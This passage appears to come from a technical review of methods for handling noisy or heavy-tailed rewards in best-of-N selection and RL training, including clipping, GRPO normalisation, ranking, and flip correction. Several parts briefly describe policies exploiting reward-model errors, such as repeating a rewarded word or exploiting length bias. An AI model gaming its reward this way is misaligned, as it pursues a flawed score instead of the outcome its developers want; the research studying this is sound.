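1. Split the prompts into two halves. In the first half, compare the accuracy of the top-scoring responses with that of all responses.
2. If the top responses are less accurate, choose the N that works best on these prompts. Otherwise keep the full budget.
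3. Check the chosen N on the second half.

On the public data, this cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.9 points across all 65. A softer rule, which chooses at random but favours higher ranks, did almost as well. The audit also predicted where a cap would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good a predictor. The audit's advantage would be clearer for a reward model that ranks most answers well and fails only at the top. This happened in the simulations, but the real data contained no clear case of it.

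Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. Sampling stops if the other distribution has a wider spread and the number of samples has passed the estimated N*.

They tested it on the pools of 10,000 responses described earlier. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the wider spread, so their normal model predicts that best-of-N will eventually fail. Yet with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, overall accuracy was still rising, from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. In many cases, accuracy may start to fall only at larger N. The normal model may also be too pessimistic, because the scores of wrong answers were often skewed towards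 low values, and very low scores widen the spread but are never selected.

On problems where accuracy eventually fell, it dropped from about 16% to 4.9%, and early stopping raised the final accuracy to 8.6%. Much of the loss remained, perhaps because N* often comes after the peak. Overall accuracy hardly changed (39.4% instead of 39.5%), but the rule used 28% fewer samples. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, it used 32% fewer samples and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. So far, the evidence that the rule saves computation is stronger than the evidence that it protects against bad selections.

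The rule can do harm when wrong answers have a higher mean and a narrower spread than correct ones, because accuracy would then recover at large N. This happened in only 1.4% of cases.

### Best-of-Tails

*Best-of-Tails* adjusts how strongly selection favours high scores instead of limiting N. It calls a score distribution heavy-tailed when many scores lie near a fixed maximum, which is almost the opposite of the term's usual meaning.

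The method divides all scores by the maximum, so they lie between 0 and 1. It assumes that the share of responses within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ = 10, about 79% of responses are within 0.1 of the maximum, and the method classifies the tail as heavy. If κ = 0.1, only one in ten billion are, and it classifies the tail as light.

A Hill estimator applied to the distances from the maximum gives κ for each prompt. The method then sets

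α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant that the user chooses, and picks a response at random with weights proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where r is the score and λ controls the strength of selection. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential in the score, as under a KL penalty. At α = 2, they are linear, as under a chi-squared penalty. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 has 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times under the linear rule. The method therefore leans towards the exponential rule when scores near the maximum are rare and towards the linear rule when they are common.

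In tests with up to 1,024 samples on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions, ordinary best-of-N and the exponential rule often lost accuracy at large N, while the linear rule stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* reports that its adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the decline. A test on chat responses gave similar results, though the judge was another reward model.

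These results support adapting the strength of selection to each prompt, but they don't show that the method detects heavy-tailed errors. Its regret bound uses only an average size for the reward model's error, regardless of how heavy the tail is. The estimate, κ, also depends on where the maximum is. In the earlier example, the scores above a threshold of 10 were 12, 15, 20 and 40, and the ordinary Hill estimate suggested infinite variance. For these scores, κ is 0.46 with a maximum of 50 and 0.012 with a maximum of 1,000. If κ₀ stays at 0.1, the value in the chat test, α falls from 1.82 to 1.11, which moves the method towards the exponential rule. But selection becomes weaker, because dividing by a larger maximum also shrinks the scores. With λ = 0.1, the score of 40 has about 3.1 times the weight of the score of 12 under the first maximum, but only about 1.3 times under the second.

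*Best-of-Tails* acknowledges that the Hill estimate can mislead when scores form several clusters. A more serious limitation is that scores alone cannot show whether the top-scoring responses are good. On the public data, Gui and colleagues predicted harmful selection from the spread of the top scores and did worse than chance. They could not test *Best-of-Tails* itself, because the scores in that data have no fixed maximum.

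## Clipping, normalising and ranking rewards

Developers often change the rewards before the algorithm learns from them, usually to keep training stable. This is simpler than using robust estimators, stronger penalties or careful selection, which all leave the rewards as they are. However, every change to the rewards discards some information about which behaviour is better.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces every reward beyond a limit with the limit. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early and influential example, used the same network design and settings for seven video games. During training, it counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, because scores differ too much between games for one learning rate to suit them all without clipping. Across 57 Atari games, the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video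 Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

The 2013 paper acknowledged that its agent could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both count as 1 after clipping (*Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016). If every non-zero reward is larger than 1, the agent learns to score as often as possible, regardless of the amounts. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that clipping can make a problem easier and still give good results, and the 2016 paper found that performance on some games was worse without clipping.

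Clipping works poorly in Pitfall, where penalties can be as small as −1 and treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000. If an agent takes 50 penalties of −1 to reach a treasure worth 2,000, its true gain is 1,950, but clipping reduces the treasure to 1 and the total to −49. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that clipping made learning nearly impossible in this game, while multiplying all rewards by 0.001 worked. Multiplying by a positive constant never changes which action is best, but it leaves outliers just as large relative to the other rewards.

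Clipping can also make the worse of two actions look better. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 200 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. B's average reward is 2, but clipping rewards at 10 reduces it to 0.1, and more data only makes the algorithm more likely to rank A first. B stays ahead only if the limit is above 100. A truncated mean would eventually include the full 200 because its cutoff rises with the number of samples.

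Squashing functions compress large rewards instead of cutting them off. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small constant. This function is invertible, so 200 and 10 remain distinguishable. But if we ignore the small last term, rewards of 1 and 200 become 0.41 and 13.2, which gives A an average of 0.41 and B only 0.13. Converting B's average back to the original scale gives 0.28 instead of 2. Squashing preserves the order of individual rewards but not the order of averages, so it is risky when an action's value comes from rare large payoffs.

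### Signal or error

Whether clipping is a mistake here can't be determined from the rewards alone, because it depends on where the 200 came from. Clipping leads to the worse action if the 200 is a customer's payment, but to the right one if it is a scoring error on a worthless response, since B is then worth nothing.

Knowledge of the task can help a developer decide whether an extreme reward is signal or noise. An Atari score defines the goal, so a very high score is signal. If an answer can only be right or wrong, a score far above those of known right answers cannot reflect extra quality, so clipping near the top of their range loses little information. When neither case applies, the developer can check a few dozen of the highest-scoring responses by hand or with a scorer that works differently.

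### Normalising within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for training language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G responses with rewards R₁, …, R_G, and each response gets the advantage

(its reward − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Unlike PPO, GRPO doesn't need a separate network to predict rewards.

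Suppose seven of eight responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The table shows what happens as the eighth reward grows.

| Eighth reward | Its advantage | Advantage of the response with reward 7 | Advantage of the response with reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.53 | 1.09 | −1.53 |
| 100 | 2.64 | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.39 |

When one reward in a group of G rewards grows by a large amount M, the mean rises by M/G and the standard deviation approaches M√(G − 1)/G. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that the outlier's advantage therefore approaches √(G − 1). In a group of eight, this limit is √7, or about 2.65, however large the outlier is. The other advantages approach −1/√7, or about −0.38.

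This limits the damage from an enormous error, but training still changes some responses' probabilities in the wrong direction. The response with reward 7 was among the best, yet training now makes it less likely, by almost the same amount as the worst response. An enormous negative error instead makes all seven other responses more likely, including the bad ones.

Li and colleagues measured this loss of contrast in 5,000 groups of 16 responses to mathematics problems, scored by a learned reward model. Shifting one score in each group by 4 or 16 times the standard deviation of all scores reduced the typical difference between the other advantages to 14.5% or 3.6% of its original size, respectively. These shifts were extreme, because the standard deviation of all scores was about seven times the typical spread within a group. By their formula, an outlier in a group of 16 has to be roughly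 seven within-group standard deviations away to halve the contrast.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose a group contains four responses of each type. In 96% of groups, no B response receives a reward of 200, so each A gets an advantage of 1 and each B gets −1, a total of −4 for B. In nearly all the rest, one B gets 2.65 and the other three get about −0.39 each, a total of about 1.5. On average, training pushes the model towards A, although B's average reward is twice as high.

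*AlphaBet* (2026) found a related problem when training language models to forecast events. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model produces forecasts of 10% and 5%. Under squared error, the 5% forecast scores slightly better when the event doesn't happen and much worse when it does, so the 10% forecast scores better on average. Standardisation makes the two differences the same size, so the 5% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten, gets the higher average reward. In *AlphaBet*'s experiments, standardisation made forecasts too extreme, and removing it improved the probabilities without significantly changing how often the top forecast was right.

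Dividing by the group's standard deviation also exaggerates small differences between scores. Eight equally good responses with scores between 3.00 and 3.07 get the same range of advantages as eight responses with scores between 1 and 8. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that this amplifies noise when scores are noisy and close together. In its tests with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses.

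A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It correctly favours B in the example above. But if the 1,000 in the table is an error, that error gets an advantage of 871.5 instead of 2.65.

### Robust versions of GRPO

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. In the group with the 1,000 reward, the median is 4.5 and the median absolute deviation is 2. The response with reward 7 gets an advantage of 1.25, so training again makes it more likely. But the response with reward 1,000 gets an advantage of about 498 and dominates the update.

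Li and colleagues prove that this dilemma is general. As long as the method divides every raw deviation from a robust centre by the same number, it cannot both limit the outlier and preserve the differences between the other responses. Their solution first replaces each deviation u with

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is close to u for small deviations and never exceeds κ in size. With κ = 3 and a centre of 4.5, the rewards of 1, 7 and 1,000 get advantages of −1.27, 1.07 and 1.68. In the test with the largest shifts, this preserved 52% of the contrast, compared with 3.5% for a robust centre alone.

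The effect on trained models was smaller. Changing only the advantages raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 point over three runs, and two-thirds of that gain came from solving one more problem in a 30-problem contest. A second change, which limits outliers in the probability ratios, contributed more.

Kim's gains were largest for small groups. With two responses per prompt, a small Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 78.9% to 83.5%, while with eight the gain was less than 0.1 points. Kim's method draws an extra response, but drawing the extra response and still using the mean gave only 79.7%. The rewards in this test were 0, 1.5 or 2, so the result shows that the median helps in small groups but gives little evidence about how it handles very large errors.

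### Ranking instead of scores

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards the sizes of the rewards and uses only their order. The best response in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. In a group of eight, the step is 4/7, or about 0.57. A top reward of 1,000 has the same effect as a top reward of 8, and the other seven responses keep the same advantages. Raising the scores to a power, as Zhang and colleagues did to make tails heavier, would not change any of the advantages.

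Choi and colleagues argue that reward models are better at ordering responses than at measuring how much they differ, because the models learn from comparisons. They compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 judged summaries and chat responses from the two methods after equal amounts of training. GOPO's win rate ranged from 46% to 62%, was usually above 50%, and averaged about 55% at the end. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and the judge rated the two methods about equal at that point.

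Part of this speed may come from larger updates. The average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO but 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) under GOPO, or about 1.7 for a group of eight. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO moves away from the starting policy faster, so comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would be fairer than at equal steps. They also did not test heavy-tailed rewards, where ranking should have the clearest advantage.

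Ranking gives a narrow win the same reward as a decisive one. Eight nearly identical responses still get advantages from 2 to −2, even if their order is mostly noise. *RRC* (2026), which also builds rewards from rankings, argues that rewards should reflect the strength of a preference so that training doesn't treat all differences as equally informative. Ranking favours A over B because B comes last 99% of the time.

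The best of eight wrong answers also gets an advantage of 2. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that GRPO has a similar problem when answers can earn partial credit, because a wrong answer gets a positive advantage if it beats the group's average.

Ranking also doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a reward error that it can increase step by step. In the experiment where Kwa and colleagues rewarded the word "the", the response with the most repetitions would often still rank first, so training would keep increasing the number of repetitions. Clipping would have stopped this, because further repetitions would not raise the reward once the score reached the limit.

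### Correcting flipped rewards

Many language models now train on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. These rewards can't have heavy tails, but the checker can make mistakes. A program may reject a correct answer because of how a fraction is formatted, and a language model acting as judge may accept a wrong answer that sounds methodical.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, describe such mistakes with two flip rates. A wrong answer gets a reward of 1 with probability ρ⁺, and a right answer gets 0 with probability ρ⁻. If r is the observed reward, the corrected reward is

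(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, an observed reward of 1 becomes 1.14 and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.29. The corrected reward then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 ≈ 1 for a right answer and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0 for a wrong one, which are the true rewards.

This correction has no effect on its own under GRPO, because standardising the rewards cancels any shift or positive scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the observed standard deviation with an estimate of its value without flips.

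Under Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean still cancels the shift, leaving only the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same flip rates for every prompt, so the correction multiplies all advantages by the same number, 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). This scaling has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty and taking larger steps. The correction compensates for the smaller reward differences that flips cause, but it doesn't reveal which rewards are wrong.

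To estimate the flip rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and replaced half of the correct answers with wrong ones. On school mathematics, the correction raised the accuracy of a small Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other three combinations of language model and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points, and scores on two programming tests rose by 1.5 and 0.1 points.

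Some of these gains may be due to chance or to the larger updates. One test applied the correction under GRPO without adjusting the standard deviation, which should be equivalent to no correction. But accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, a larger change than the 2.7-point gain from the full method in the same test. In a simulation where the true flip rates were 0.1 and 0.2, the small Llama model reached 71.0% with corrected rewards but only 65.7% with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. The change in scale could also explain this result, and a baseline with a tuned KL penalty and learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

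### Giving doubtful groups less weight

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, are concerned with right answers that come from faulty reasoning, and the reverse. Their method, S-GRPO, assumes that every reward flips with the same probability p. If a share m of the group has a reward of 1, the estimated true share is

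t = (m − p)/(1 − 2p),

limited to between 0 and 1. S-GRPO multiplies the group's usual GRPO advantages by

(1 − 2p) · √(t(1 − t)/(m(1 − m))).

This weight minimises the expected squared difference from the advantages that the true rewards would give. The table shows the weights for a group of eight, and swapping right and wrong answers does not change them.

| Answers marked right | Weight if p = 0.10 | Weight if p = 0.15 |
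|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 |

Ignoring a single success can make sense, because if p is 0.15 and all eight answers are wrong, there is a 73% chance that at least one gets a reward of 1 by mistake. But a model most needs to learn from rare successes on hard problems, and a small change in p decides whether those successes count. Shen and colleagues set p by hand rather than measuring it, using 0.10 for their largest model and 0.15 for the other two.

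The GRPO version of El Mansouri and colleagues' method can instead give the same doubtful group a very large weight. With one success in eight and flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, its estimate of the true variance is negative, so the method replaces the estimate with a small positive number and divides by the square root of that number.

When Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of rewards at random, GRPO learned nothing in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. Without the added flips, S-GRPO's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 2.2 to 2.5 points higher than Dr. GRPO's. They reran Dr. GRPO for only one of the three models and took the other two results from earlier work. Their own scores are averages over each run's three best checkpoints, which somewhat inflates them.

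### Which noise each remedy handles

| Remedy | Rare, huge errors | Random flips | Bias shared by all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | limits them, but also limits real payoffs | no effect on rewards of 0 or 1 | remains |
| GRPO normalisation | limits them, but blurs the other responses | does not correct them | remains |
| Ranking | limits them and keeps the other responses distinct | does not correct them | remains |
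| Flip correction | not designed for them | restores the average reward if the rates are right | remains if the rates come from the same raters |
| S-GRPO | not designed for them | gives doubtful groups less weight | remains |

A bias shared by all raters can survive clipping, normalising and ranking. If every rater adds half a star to long answers, a long answer that deserves 3.8 stars gets 4.3, more than a short answer that deserves and gets 4.0. Both ratings are within the scale, so clipping at its ends changes nothing. The long answer also has the higher advantage after normalisation and the higher rank. Estimating flip rates by comparing these raters with one another doesn't reveal the bias either, because they all prefer the long answer and the estimated error rate is therefore zero.

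No transformation of the ratings can solve this, because a shared bias produces the same ratings as a shared preference. Raters who really valued length at half a star would also add half a star to the long answer, but for them it would be the better answer.

Using several reward models doesn't help if they all learn from the same ratings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which policies exploited features that every reward model in a group wrongly favoured. The paper's own method gives less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage. This can catch uncertain judgements, but not a strong preference for length that the model learned from all its raters.

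Flip correction can remove a shared bias if the flip rates are measured on answers already known to be right or wrong, and measured separately for the feature that causes the bias. Suppose a checker accepts 30% of wrong long answers but only 5% of wrong short ones, and rejects 10% of right answers of either length. A single flip rate for all wrong answers would give wrong long answers a higher average reward than wrong short ones. With separate rates, an accepted long answer gets 1.17 and a rejected one gets −0.50, so wrong long answers average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.50 = 0, and wrong short answers also average 0. Someone must first suspect that length matters and know which answers are right. For essays or advice, the raters' opinions may be the only evidence available.
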